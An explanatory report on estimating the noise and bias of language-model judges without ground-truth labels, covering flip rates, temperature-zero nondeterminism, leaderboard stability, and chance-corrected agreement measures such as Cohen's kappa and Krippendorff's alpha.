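# Measuring the noise of language-model judges without ground-truth labels

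## Language-model judges and the kinds of error in their verdicts

A language-model judge is a language model that grades what other models write. An evaluator gives it a prompt with a question, one or two answers and instructions for grading. The judge replies, usually with a short explanation followed by a verdict, which a program then extracts. This practice, usually called "LLM-as-a-judge", became the main way to evaluate open-ended writing after 2023. The verdicts contain errors, which evaluators can measure by comparing the verdicts with answers known to be right, but no such answers exist for much of what judges grade. Statisticians and evaluators have therefore tried to work out how much they can learn about a judge's errors from its verdicts alone.

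In this report, a judge is one language model with one fixed prompt. An item is a question with either one answer to score or two answers to compare. A run is one independent call to the judge on an item, with nothing changed between runs.

### Formats and uses

Verdicts come in three common formats. In a pairwise choice, the judge picks the better of two answers, A and B; many prompts also allow a tie. In scoring, the judge gives one answer a number, often from 1 to 10. With a checklist, the judge answers yes/no questions about one answer ("Does it mention the side effects?") and a program counts the yeses.

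The format affects which errors can occur. A pairwise choice doesn't show how much better the preferred answer is. Scores do, but Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI evaluation, points out that the steps on such a scale need not be equal and that judges use scales differently. One judge may give 4s and 5s where another gives 2s and 3s, even though both rank the answers identically. Checklists replace one vague question with several narrow ones, but if the judge answers them all in a single reply, an early misreading can make several answers wrong.

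Leaderboards are the most visible use of language-model judges. Ayyagari, an engineer at Google, uses three of them in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of judge stability. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn prompts, and the judge scores each reply from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, and the judge compares each new answer with a stored answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4. Arena-Hard also compares new answers with stored ones, using 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between chatbots' replies. A model's position on the two pairwise leaderboards depends on its win rate against the stored answers, with a tie counting as half a win.

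Judges also supply training signals, a use that Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, lists alongside leaderboards. Developers collect verdicts on pairs of answers and use them to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. They then use these scores to train a chatbot. Errors probably matter differently here, because scattered mistakes partly cancel over thousands of pairs, whereas a judge that always favours long answers will tend to produce a chatbot that writes them.

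A gold label is a verdict that people accept as correct and can use to check a judge. Gold labels are easy to get for arithmetic problems or code that comes with tests, and evaluators often don't need a judge for these. Stanford AIMS Lab lists creative writing, safety and open-ended reasoning as tasks that software cannot score automatically, so evaluators use judges for them. They can pay people to label the items instead, but people disagree about such tasks too, so a label based on a majority vote is partly a convention. A label on a pair of answers also applies only to that pair, so evaluators need new labels when the next model writes new answers.

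### A verdict as a random draw

Yagubyan defines a judge's trial as a "stochastic mapping" from inputs to a verdict of A, B or a tie, meaning that the same inputs can yield different verdicts. The inputs are the question, the two answers, the prompt template and the settings (which model, what temperature, which answer comes first). Ties aside, the judge's behaviour on an item under given conditions can be summarised by p, the probability that it picks answer A. Each run is then a toss of a weighted coin, and an evaluator sees only the results of the tosses, not p itself.

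Write 1 for a verdict in favour of A and 0 for a verdict in favour of B. The verdicts then have mean p and variance p(1 − p). This variance is the random noise on the item: the variation between runs under identical conditions. It is zero when p is 0 or 1, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p = 0.5 and the judge is, in effect, guessing. Averaging over n independent runs divides it by n. (For scores from 1 to 10 the same idea holds, with the variance of the scores in place of p(1 − p).)

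Systematic bias is a shift in p caused by some feature other than the quality of the answers, in the same direction whenever that feature is present. Familiar examples are favouring the answer shown first, the longer answer, or answers that the judge's own model wrote.

Suppose that on one item a judge picks A with probability p = 0.9 when A comes first and p = 0.6 when A comes second. The two answers are the same in both orders, so quality cannot explain the gap of 0.3. The noise, p(1 − p), also differs between the orders. It is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 with A first and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 with A second.

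If an evaluator always shows A first and makes 100 runs, the share of verdicts for A will be about 0.9, with a standard error of √(0.09/100) = 0.03. Ten thousand runs lower the standard error to 0.003, but the estimate still contains the whole effect of the order. More runs reduce random noise but not systematic bias.

Showing A first in half of the runs helps, since the average becomes 0.75. This is the judge's preference without the effect of order if order adds or subtracts the same amount of probability, here 0.15. If order instead moves the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by equal amounts up and down, the order-free value is about 0.79. We can tell from the two probabilities that order matters on this item, and by how much in total, but not which of these values is right.

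If a coin toss decides the order before each run, the verdicts have mean 0.75 and variance 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Of this variance, 0.165 is the average of the two noise figures, and the remaining 0.0225 (0.15 squared) comes from the difference between the orders. An evaluator who kept no record of the order would mistake the full 0.1875 for random noise. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends randomising the order and averaging, and describes this as turning position bias into noise. This works well for producing a fair leaderboard, but it loses information about what is wrong with the judge unless the program logs the order of every run.

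Order is a convenient example because an evaluator can reverse it. Suppose that A is also the longer answer, that this judge favours length, and that the order-averaged p would be 0.45 on quality alone instead of 0.75. The length bias shifts p by 0.3 towards A in both orders, so the judge usually prefers A when on quality alone it would usually prefer B. Neither rerunning the judge nor swapping the answers reveals this bias, and a second judge would reveal it only if it did not favour length to the same degree. No statistic computed from the verdicts alone can detect a shared bias, which is a systematic bias common to every run, condition and judge in the data.

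A judge's verdicts can therefore be reproducible but wrong. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a thermometer that is reliable but always reads two degrees too high. In the extreme case, a judge always picks whichever answer comes first. Its p is 1 with A first and 0 with A second, so its random noise is zero in each order, even though its verdicts have nothing to do with the answers. Noise does limit correctness, because a judge that contradicts itself on an item must be wrong in some of its runs, whatever the right verdict is. Ayyagari states that the study examines the internal consistency of judges and not their correctness.

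### What an evaluator can vary without labels

Measurement theorists use the word "facet" for a condition of measurement that can vary. Yagubyan distinguishes instability between runs, biases such as a preference for the first answer, sensitivity to prompt wording and temperature, and disagreement between judge models. Stanford AIMS Lab adds the choice of items. The five main facets are therefore run, answer order, prompt wording, judge model and items.

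Varying the run means calling the judge again. If the provider returns a cached reply to an identical request, the second "run" is a copy of the first, and the judge looks more consistent than it is. Ayyagari suggests turning caching off where the provider allows it, or otherwise adding a meaningless string to the prompt. Because the string slightly changes the wording, it mixes the run and wording facets.

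Varying the order costs one more call and is the cleanest manipulation of the five, since the texts do not change and neither does their quality. Wording is less clean. Yagubyan compares a template that opens "You are an impartial judge" with one that asks for "a fair and unbiased evaluator" and adds step-by-step instructions. The two are meant to be equivalent, but that is the experimenter's opinion, and a judge that behaves differently under them may be responding to a real difference in the instructions. (Strictly, a new wording makes a new judge, since a judge is a model together with its prompt.)

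A different judge model has different tendencies, so comparing its verdicts with the first judge's may expose a bias that the first judge repeats in every run. This is presumably less likely when both models come from the same developer and had similar training.

The choice of items is another source of error. A benchmark of 500 prompts is a sample from all the prompts its makers might have used, and another sample would produce somewhat different model rankings. The choice affects the totals that evaluators compute from the verdicts, not the judge's verdict on any particular item, so this error would remain even if the judge had no noise.

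None of the five requires a gold label. An evaluator can rerun, swap, reword, replace the judge or draw new items, and count how often the results change. A label is needed to decide which result is right when two conditions disagree. Testing the effect of features of the answers themselves also requires a label or something like it. For example, an evaluator can test for a preference for length by padding an answer with extra sentences, but someone must then confirm that the padding left its quality unchanged, a check that isn't needed when testing the effect of order.

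### Why temperature zero does not remove the noise

In theory, setting a language model's temperature to zero removes random noise from its output. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every candidate token. Temperature controls how it chooses among them. At temperature 1 the model draws a token according to the computed probabilities, while at zero it always takes the most probable one, so the same prompt should always yield the same text.

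Even if this worked perfectly, it would mostly hide how close a verdict was. If the judge replies with a single letter, temperature zero would turn the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 on the item above into 1, and the effect of the order would vanish from the verdicts along with the noise. On an item with p = 0.6 in one order and 0.4 in the other, the probabilities would become 1 and 0, so a modest effect of the order would look like a total reversal. The calculation is more complicated for a judge that writes out its reasoning first, because temperature zero also fixes one line of reasoning out of the many it might have followed.

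In practice, verdicts are not fully repeatable even at temperature 0. Anthropic has warned in its developer documentation that results at temperature 0.0 "will not be fully deterministic". The best-supported explanation is in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Computers round the numbers they add, so the order of addition can change the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Two identical requests can therefore produce very slightly different probabilities. This usually doesn't affect the reply, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that when two tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last digits can change which one ranks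 first. The rest of the reply can then differ too.

A second source of instability in many large models is the router, the component of a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network. According to *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025), a tiny numerical difference can change which parts the router selects, so a rounding error can cause a large change in output.

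All of this concerns language models in general, and the studies of judges do not test the hypothesis that it explains why judges' verdicts change at temperature zero. Ayyagari names batched arithmetic, expert routing and the spreading of requests over different hardware as likely sources, but says that no one can isolate them in a commercial service seen only from outside. Isolating them matters less for the statistics, because a user cannot hold the batch fixed, so its effect counts as part of the variation between runs.

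Evaluators are also losing the option to set the temperature. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the setting from their requests whenever a GPT-6 model's reasoning is on, and reasoning cannot be turned off in GPT-6 Astra. Requests that set a temperature can fail on Claude Haiku 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Gemini 3.6 Flash accepts the value but ignores it, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*. This is arguably worse, because an evaluator who sets the temperature to zero may never notice that it had no effect. Evaluators can't reduce the noise of these judges by lowering the temperature, so they have to measure it.

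### Five approaches and three disputes

Five approaches estimate a judge's noise without gold labels. The simplest is to rerun the judge and measure how often its verdict changes, using flip rates and consistency scores. Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha measure how far verdicts agree beyond chance. Cycle counts tally sets of pairwise verdicts that fit no ranking, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Item response theory fits a statistical model in which each answer has a hidden quality and judges differ in how strongly their verdicts depend on it. Generalizability theory varies several facets of the measurement at once and divides the variance in the scores among them.

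Researchers draw conflicting conclusions about which of these measures can distinguish random noise from systematic bias, whether cycles come from noise or from stable preferences that no ranking can express, and how many verdicts a reliable estimate requires.

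## Rerunning the judge: flip rates and consistency scores

The most direct way to measure a judge's random noise is to send it the same request several times and count how often the verdict changes. This requires neither gold labels nor a statistical model of the judge. For example, if a judge departs from its usual verdict in 14% of runs, a single run of a 100-question benchmark should include about 14 verdicts that the judge would not usually give.

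Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, argue that the plain percentage of agreement between runs is enough to measure consistency. They combined 12 models with three prompts each and had every combination give yes/no verdicts on 534 items five times at temperature zero. Agreement between runs never fell below 95.54%. They also computed a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, but found that it added almost nothing and considered it harder to interpret.

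### Several statistics under one name

Researchers use "flip rate" and "consistency" for several different quantities, so two papers' figures are often not comparable. Suppose a judge compares the same two answers N times and returns A n_A times, B n_B times and a tie n_tie times. Yagubyan defines the flip rate as 1 − max(n_A, n_B, n_tie)/N, the share of runs that differ from the most common verdict. Below, "flip rate" means this share, which is also called the "minority share". Self-consistency is the share of runs that match the most common verdict, or 1 minus the flip rate.

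Ayyagari uses "flip rate" for the rerun disagreement, the share of pairs of runs whose verdicts differ. With two outcomes, A and B, two runs differ if the first gives A and the second B, or the reverse. If a run gives A with probability p, each of these cases has probability p(1 − p), so the rerun disagreement is 2p(1 − p), twice the variance of a single verdict.

Yagubyan also reports outcome entropy, −Σ p_k log₂ p_k, where p_k is the probability of outcome k. It is 0 bits for a judge that never changes its verdict, 1 bit for an even split between two outcomes and about 1.58 bits for an even split among three. Unlike the flip rate, it depends on how the minority verdicts divide between the other outcomes.

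The strictest measure is whether all runs on an item agree. Ayyagari calls the share of items whose runs don't all agree the "waver fraction", and separately reports the rerun disagreement among those items. Multiplying the two gives the rerun disagreement over all items.

The following table gives the long-run values for an item with two outcomes.

| Statistic | Formula | p = 0.9 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
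| Flip rate (minority share) | 1 − max(p, 1 − p) | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Self-consistency | max(p, 1 − p) | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Rerun disagreement | 2p(1 − p) | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| Outcome entropy, in bits | −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| Chance that 10 runs are not unanimous | 1 − p¹⁰ − (1 − p)¹⁰ | 0.65 | 0.99 |

On a single item with two outcomes, a flip rate of f gives a rerun disagreement of 2f(1 − f), which is nearly 2f when f is small. The formula doesn't work for averages over a benchmark. If every item has a flip rate of 0.1, the rerun disagreement is 0.18. If a fifth of the items have a flip rate of 0.5 and the rest never flip, the mean flip rate is still 0.1, but the rerun disagreement is 0.10.

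The same data can look reassuring or alarming depending on the statistic. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran Qwen3-32B three times on comparisons from MT-Bench, and all three verdicts agreed in only 61.3% of cases. Most or all of the other 38.7% were two-to-one splits, in which one of the three verdicts is in the minority and two of the three possible pairs differ. The experiment therefore gives a unanimity of 61%, a rerun disagreement (the share of pairs that differ) of at least 26%, and a flip rate (the share of verdicts in the minority) of at least 13%.

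Some authors use "flip rate" and "consistency" for a different experiment, in which they reverse the order of the answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) defines "consistency" as the share of cases in which the judge gives the same result after the swap. The "swap-flip rate" of 24% to 53% in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) also measures the effect of order, so it isn't comparable to a flip rate from identical reruns.

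Flip rates also overstate noise on fine scales, because they count a change of half a mark as much as a reversal. In *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026), a model graded 291 exam criteria five times. It repeated its mark exactly on only 49.8% of them, but the marks on a criterion typically varied by about a quarter of a mark. The reliability coefficient, the share of score variance that reflects real differences among the things scored, was 0.874. For scores, the standard deviation over runs is usually more informative than a flip rate.

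### The effect of few runs and of ties

Flip rates measured from only a few runs are too low on average. The evaluator doesn't know the judge's usual verdict and has to use the most common verdict in the sample, whose share of the runs tends to be inflated by chance. For an item with p = 0.5, the true flip rate is 0.5, but the measured rate averages 0.25 with two or three runs, 0.31 with five, 0.38 with ten and 0.44 with fifty. The error is much smaller on lopsided items (at p = 0.9, three runs give 0.09 on average instead of 0.10), so using few runs mainly underestimates the flip rate on items where the judge is closest to guessing.

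The share of differing pairs doesn't have this problem, which is a good reason to prefer it when there are few runs. Its expected value is 2p(1 − p) for any number of runs from two upwards, although a figure from two runs on one item is very imprecise. Of these measures, the waver fraction depends most on the number of runs, since more runs mean more chances to see a rare verdict. An item with p = 0.99 has about a 10% chance of wavering in ten runs and about a 40% chance in fifty.

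Allowing ties raises the maximum flip rate. With two outcomes the flip rate cannot exceed 50%, but with three equally likely outcomes the most common verdict has only a third of the runs, so the flip rate is 67%. The rerun disagreement, which in general is 1 − Σ p_k², has the same maximum of two thirds. Ties explain how the highest flip rate in Yagubyan's study could exceed 50%. GPT-4.1-mini had a flip rate of 56% on a reasoning question, which Yagubyan describes as worse than an even split. The most common verdict was a tie, with 22 of 50 runs, and the other 28 runs split between A and B. The judge was very inconsistent on this question, but a flip rate above 50% is not strange when ties are possible.

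### Fifty runs on 29 questions

Yagubyan's June 2026 study used 29 questions in ten categories, each with one answer by GPT-4o-mini and one by GPT-4o. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times at temperature 1. Yagubyan chose pairs of good answers that were close in quality and calls the setup a stress test.

The mean flip rate was 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, or 13.6% overall, but the medians were only 4% and 6%. A minority of questions produced most of the flips. Each judge had eight questions with a flip rate above 20%, while the per-question results list 11 questions with no flips for GPT-4o-mini and 14 for GPT-4.1-mini, although Yagubyan's summary gives 8 and 10. Verdicts rarely flipped on knowledge and roleplay questions but often did on coding, writing and reasoning questions. The judges also differed by category. On the two ethics questions,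 GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict, whereas GPT-4.1-mini had an average flip rate of 27%.

Yagubyan concludes from a figure of 13.6% that about one in seven evaluations would change on a rerun. But 13.6% is the minority share, the fraction of runs that differ from the majority verdict on the same question. The rerun disagreement, which is the chance that two runs differ, is at least 18% for each judge when calculated from the per-question results, closer to one in five.

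It's less clear how much of this is random noise. Yagubyan randomised the order of the answers in every run, so a judge that responds to order could change its verdict for that reason alone. The size of the effect depends on what "A" stands for in the results, and the paper is inconsistent about this. In the analysis of position, A is the answer shown first. In the description of the data and the limitations, A is GPT-4o-mini's answer. (Both could be true only if GPT-4o-mini's answer always came first, which would contradict the randomisation.)

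The second meaning fits the results better. GPT-4.1-mini returned A in all 50 runs on 11 questions and B in all 50 runs on three others. If A meant the first position, the judge must have always chosen the first answer on some questions and the second on others, whatever the answers contained. A steady preference for one of the two answers is a much simpler explanation. GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict was A on 21 of the 29 questions, which Yagubyan reports as a significant bias towards the first position. But if A was GPT-4o-mini's own answer and came first only half the time, position cannot explain this result, and a preference for its own writing might. Yagubyan mentions self-preference as a possible confound.

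Under either coding, mixing the two orders can raise the flip rate but cannot lower it. The judge in the earlier example picks answer A with probability 0.9 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second. The flip rates within the two orders are 0.1 and 0.4, which average 0.25. Pooling the orders gives p = 0.75 and the same flip rate of 0.25. If the probabilities were 0.8 and 0.3 instead, the average within the orders would still be 0.25, but the pooled p would be 0.55 and the flip rate would be 0.45. With this coding, order inflates the flip rate only on items where reversing the answers changes the judge's usual choice. The rerun disagreement, however, rises whenever p differs between the orders, even in the first example, where it goes from 0.33 to 0.375. It's therefore best to treat 13.6% as an upper bound on the random noise of these judges on these questions.

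At temperature zero, with ten runs per question, the mean flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini's remaining flips came from only seven questions, with an average flip rate of about 33% and a maximum of 50%. Yagubyan attributes them to the provider's arithmetic and batching. Their concentration on a few questions fits the view in *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, that only near-ties still vary at temperature zero. If these runs also randomized the order of the answers, position bias could be another cause, because a judge with no noise that always chose the first answer would have a flip rate of about 50%.

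Yagubyan also had the judges score each answer separately, 50 times, on a scale from 1 to 10. Scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6, while the average gap between the two answers to a question was only 0.19 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Yet in direct comparisons the same judges picked winners, often very consistently. Yagubyan takes this to mean that forced choices exaggerate tiny differences. That may be right for the questions with high flip rates, but the comparison prompt allowed ties, and average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 left little room at the top of the scale for a real difference to show.

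### Ten runs on three leaderboards

Ayyagari's study, from September 2026, covers far more items with fewer runs. Ten models answered the prompts of Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, and Ayyagari kept their answers fixed. Each judge then judged the answers ten times at temperature zero. This gives 5,000 comparisons on Arena-Hard and 8,050 on AlpacaEval 2. The stored answer always came first, so order could not add to the changes as it could in Yagubyan's study, but the full study measured the noise in only one order. A pilot tested both orders on 80 prompts and found nearly the same rerun disagreement in each: 2.86% and 2.89% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 6.2% and 7.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

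The table shows the rerun disagreement in the full study, over all comparisons and among those on which the judge changed its verdict at least once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not complete AlpacaEval 2.

| Judge | Arena-Hard, all | Arena-Hard, wavering | AlpacaEval 2, all | AlpacaEval 2, wavering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 34.0% | 0.24% | 35.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | 39.8% | – | – |
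| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 39.6% | 5.29% | 39.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 37.8% | 9.71% | 40.3% |

The judges differ greatly in how often their verdicts change between reruns. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the study's main judge, changed its verdict at least once on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, while Haiku did so on about 19 comparisons out of 5,000, or about 0.4%. When verdicts on a comparison do change, the amount of variation is nearly the same across judges.

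The 40% figure is less dramatic than it looks, because ten runs that are not unanimous must disagree in at least 20% of pairs. A single dissenting run differs from the other nine, so 9 of the 45 pairs disagree. A five–five split gives 56%. If every split from one–nine to nine–one were equally common, the average would be 40.7%. Ayyagari shows that this reference value falls as the number of runs increases, from 50% with five runs to 36.8% with twenty. The observed figures are therefore about what we'd expect if wavering items ranged evenly from near-certain to undecided. Of Gemini's wavering items, 26% had just one dissenting run. The pairwise disagreement rate among wavering items is close to useless for measuring how judges differ, and nearly all the information is in the waver fraction.

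If the splits are evenly spread, the average flip rate among items whose verdicts varied between runs is about 28%, which puts Gemini's flip rate on Arena-Hard at roughly 3.5%. This falls between the 2.8% and 7.9% that Yagubyan measured at temperature zero, also with ten runs. The items are too different for a close comparison, but the two studies conflict less than their headline figures of 13.6% and 5% suggest.

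### Why the ranking survived

Many of Gemini's individual verdicts changed between runs, but its top one, top three and top five contained the same models in all ten runs on both pairwise leaderboards. Every model also stayed on the same side of a 50% win rate against the stored answers.

If two runs of the judge disagree on 4.94% of verdicts, the average variance per verdict is about 0.025, ignoring ties. Over 500 prompts, this gives the win rate a standard error of √(0.025/500), or about 0.7 percentage points. The choice of prompts matters more, since a sample of 500 prompts gives a standard error of about 2.2 points for a model with a win rate near 50%.

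The calculation also predicts which models will likely swap places when the judge is rerun. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B had win rates of 39.6% and 39.3%. With Gemini's noise, the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so a gap of 0.3 points should reverse in about a third of runs, and it reversed in four out of ten.

Ayyagari used resampling to separate the error from the choice of prompts from the error caused by the judge's variation between runs. Each pair of neighbours in the ranking passed if the higher model stayed ahead in at least 95% of resamples. With Gemini's verdicts on Arena-Hard, six of the nine pairs failed when both the prompts and the runs varied, six when only the prompts varied, and three when only the runs varied, so the ranking would have been almost as uncertain with a noiseless judge.

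The ranking was less stable with noisier judges. On Arena-Hard, Claude Sonnet 4.5's top three differed in 51% to 62% of pairs of runs, depending on how exact ties are resolved, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's top five differed in 53%. Haiku's top five also differed in 36% to 56% of pairs, even though only 0.13% of its verdicts changed between runs. Two models were almost level in fifth and sixth place, so a few changed verdicts were enough to swap them. An evaluator therefore can't determine from the flip rate alone whether a ranking is stable, because that also depends on the gaps between the models.

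*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, reports a similar pattern with scores. Ten reruns of a GPT-4o mini judge on 200 items per task gave confidence intervals 0.009 to 0.021 wide for the mean scores. These widths are small compared with the full range of the models' scores but similar to the gaps between models ranked next to each other.

### What a low flip rate can hide

A low flip rate is good news only if it reflects careful judging, and it can have other causes, such as easy items. Biskupski and Kleber's judges mostly had to decide whether a text was harmful or a statement correct, and many such cases are clear. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 16 judges at temperature zero on two benchmarks. Judges' average self-agreement was 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on JudgeBench, which has harder items. Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped from 0.988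 to 0.915, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at about 0.98. Because a flip rate depends on both the judge and the items, an evaluator shouldn't assume it will hold on a new benchmark.

Cached replies can also produce a low flip rate. Ayyagari did not disable caching and so treats the measured rates as lower bounds. If cached replies were more common for some judges than for others, they could explain part of the large gap between Haiku and the other judges.

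High self-agreement may also come from a fixed habit. Norman and colleagues, who did disable caching, found that Qwen 3 8B agreed with itself more than any of their other judges on MT-Bench, at 0.992. But over pairs shown in both orders, it chose the first position at a rate 19 percentage points away from the 50% expected of an unbiased judge. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a self-agreement of 0.988, the deviation was 12.5 points. This pattern, which they call a paradox, is just a milder form of the noiseless judge that always picks the first answer, and swapping the answers exposes it.

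Judges that give scores can also be consistently wrong. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small judges score 300 short answers three times each, from 0 to 100. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. Their scores correlated only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average scores of nine people, and were on average 23 and 10 points higher than the people's scores. The people's scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another, so disagreement among them doesn't explain the gap. Both judges are weak by current standards, and stronger ones may well do better.

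Forcing the flip rate down doesn't necessarily improve the verdicts. *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (Schroeder and Wood-Doughty, 2024) points out that deterministic settings still give only a single sample from the judge's distribution, which can mislead. *GYROval* (2026) cites Miller's related warning that lowering the temperature may just move the variance from within items to between them, or remove it by adding bias. In Miller's example with true/false questions, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 tripled the variance of the estimate, from 1/12 to 1/4, and raised its expected value from 2/3 to 3/4.

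Haldar and Hockenmaier tested this with human labels on whether summaries were faithful to their sources. Qwen3-32B's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful summaries) was 79.4% for a single run with sampling. Turning sampling off made its judgments repeatable but lowered balanced accuracy very slightly, to 79.2%. A majority vote over three sampled runs reached 80.6%. Two other judges showed the same pattern, with gains of 2.3 and 2.5 points from the majority vote.

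By contrast, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, found that averaging repeated calls made scores more stable but not more accurate. The results are compatible because averaging reduces random noise but not systematic bias, such as grading too strictly or too leniently. Two of the essay judges correlated equally well with human scores but differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays.

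Rerunning one judge also doesn't measure how much verdicts vary between prompts or between models. When Yagubyan switched to a second prompt with the same meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Some of these may have changed by chance, since each majority came from only 20 runs. Ayyagari listed 15 pairs of models and predicted which of each pair would rank higher, based mainly on their makers' product tiers, model generations and public leaderboards. Twelve of the predictions held in all ten runs with Gemini as the judge, but only eight held in every run of every judge.

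## Correcting agreement for chance: Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Raw agreement includes agreement that occurs by chance. If a judge ignored the answers and tossed a fair coin for every verdict, two runs would still agree on about half of the items. If the coin came up A 90% of the time, they would agree on 82% (0.9² + 0.1²). A useful judge can also agree with itself 82% of the time, if it picks A with probability 0.9 on half of the items and 0.1 on the other half. In a more extreme example from Haldar and Hockenmaier, one of two labels makes up 95% of verdicts, so chance alone produces 90.5% agreement and an observed 90% is worse than guessing.

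The coin and the useful judge both have a flip rate of 10% on every item, so flip rates cannot distinguish them, but chance-corrected agreement can. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected under a stated model of chance, divided by the largest possible value of that difference. Evaluators mostly use two versions, Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha.

### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa (κ) compares two sets of verdicts on the same items, such as two runs of one judge. Let p_o be the share of items on which they agree. The model of chance keeps each run's label frequencies but assumes that the labels fall on the items at random. If label k makes up a share r_k of one run's verdicts and s_k of the other's, the expected agreement is p_e = Σ r_k s_k. The observed agreement exceeds this by p_o − p_e, and perfect agreement would exceed it by 1 − p_e, so

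κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e).

Perfect agreement gives 1, agreement at the level of chance gives 0, and anything worse is negative.

Suppose two runs agree on 90 of 100 items, and each run has 50 verdicts for A and 50 for B. Then p_e = 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and κ = 0.4/0.5 = 0.80.

Correcting for chance lowers raw agreement by p_o − κ = (1 − p_o) × p_e/(1 − p_e). With two equally common labels, the last factor is 1, so κ is lower than raw agreement by the share of items on which the runs disagree. This may be why Biskupski and Kleber found that the correction added almost nothing, because their runs agreed on more than 95% of items and, with balanced labels, κ would be less than five points lower. The factor grows as the labels become less balanced, reaching 4.6 for a 90/10 split and about 50 for 99/1.

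### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha (α) starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o/D_e.

D_o is the average distance between two verdicts on the same item, and D_e is the average distance between any two verdicts in the data set, regardless of item. If all disagreements count equally, the distance is 0 for identical verdicts and 1 for different ones. D_o for a judge's reruns is then the rerun disagreement, which is 0.10 in the example. The 200 verdicts include 100 of each label, so D_e, the probability that two verdicts drawn without replacement differ, is 2 × 100 × 100/(200 × 199), or 0.5025, and α is 0.801. Menzner and Leidner (2026) point out in *Multi-Label Agreement* that α with equal distances is the same as Fleiss's κ, an extension of κ to more than two raters, apart from this small adjustment for drawing without replacement.

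α can also use unequal distances, which matters for scores and for verdicts with ties. For ordered labels c and k, Krippendorff's ordinal distance is

δ(c, k) = (n_c + … + n_k − (n_c + n_k)/2)²,

where n_g is the number of verdicts with label g and the sum runs over all labels from c to k. Take the order A, tie, B. If A and B are equally common, changing from A to B counts four times as much as changing from A to a tie, which seems reasonable. But the distances depend on the label frequencies. If 80% of verdicts are A, 10% are ties and 10% are B, a change between A and a tie counts about 20 times as much as a change between a tie and B, and few evaluators would choose that weighting deliberately.

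Haldar and Hockenmaier say ordinal distances often lower α, while Stanford AIMS Lab says distance weights raise it by giving credit for near misses. Both can happen because the distances affect both D_o and D_e. Compared with random pairs of verdicts, if the disagreements between runs are mostly near misses, α rises, and if they are mostly reversals, it falls.

Krippendorff's α also tolerates missing verdicts, because it uses whatever pairs of verdicts are present. An item with four verdicts out of five still contributes six pairs, and only an item with a single verdict drops out. In *Code as a Weapon*, Young and Moody (2026) had five judges sort 6,675 prompts into two categories. One judge returned refusals for 123 prompts, so they calculated Fleiss's κ on the remaining 6,552. With α they could have kept the other judges' verdicts on all 123.

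For reruns of one judge with two outcomes, α has a simple relation to the noise p(1 − p) of a single verdict. D_o is the average of 2p(1 − p) over the items, and D_e is 2p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the average of p. So

α = 1 − (average noise)/(total variance of the verdicts).

This makes α a reliability coefficient, the share of variance that comes from differences between items, so it depends on the items as well as the judge. The weighted coin has p = 0.9 on every item, so all of its variance is noise and α is 0. The useful judge has the same noise, 0.09, but a total variance of 0.25, which gives α = 0.64.

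Rerun α also limits how closely a judge can agree with other verdicts. With two outcomes, the long-run κ between single runs of the judge and any other set of verdicts, including perfectly correct ones, cannot exceed √α. The limit for the useful judge is 0.8, which the judge reaches if its usual verdict is always right. An evaluator can calculate this limit without gold labels, but the judge's actual agreement may be lower.

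### Comparing a judge with itself, with other judges and with people

According to Stanford AIMS Lab, these coefficients can measure agreement between repeated runs of one judge, between different judges, and between a judge and people. Only agreement with people requires human labels.

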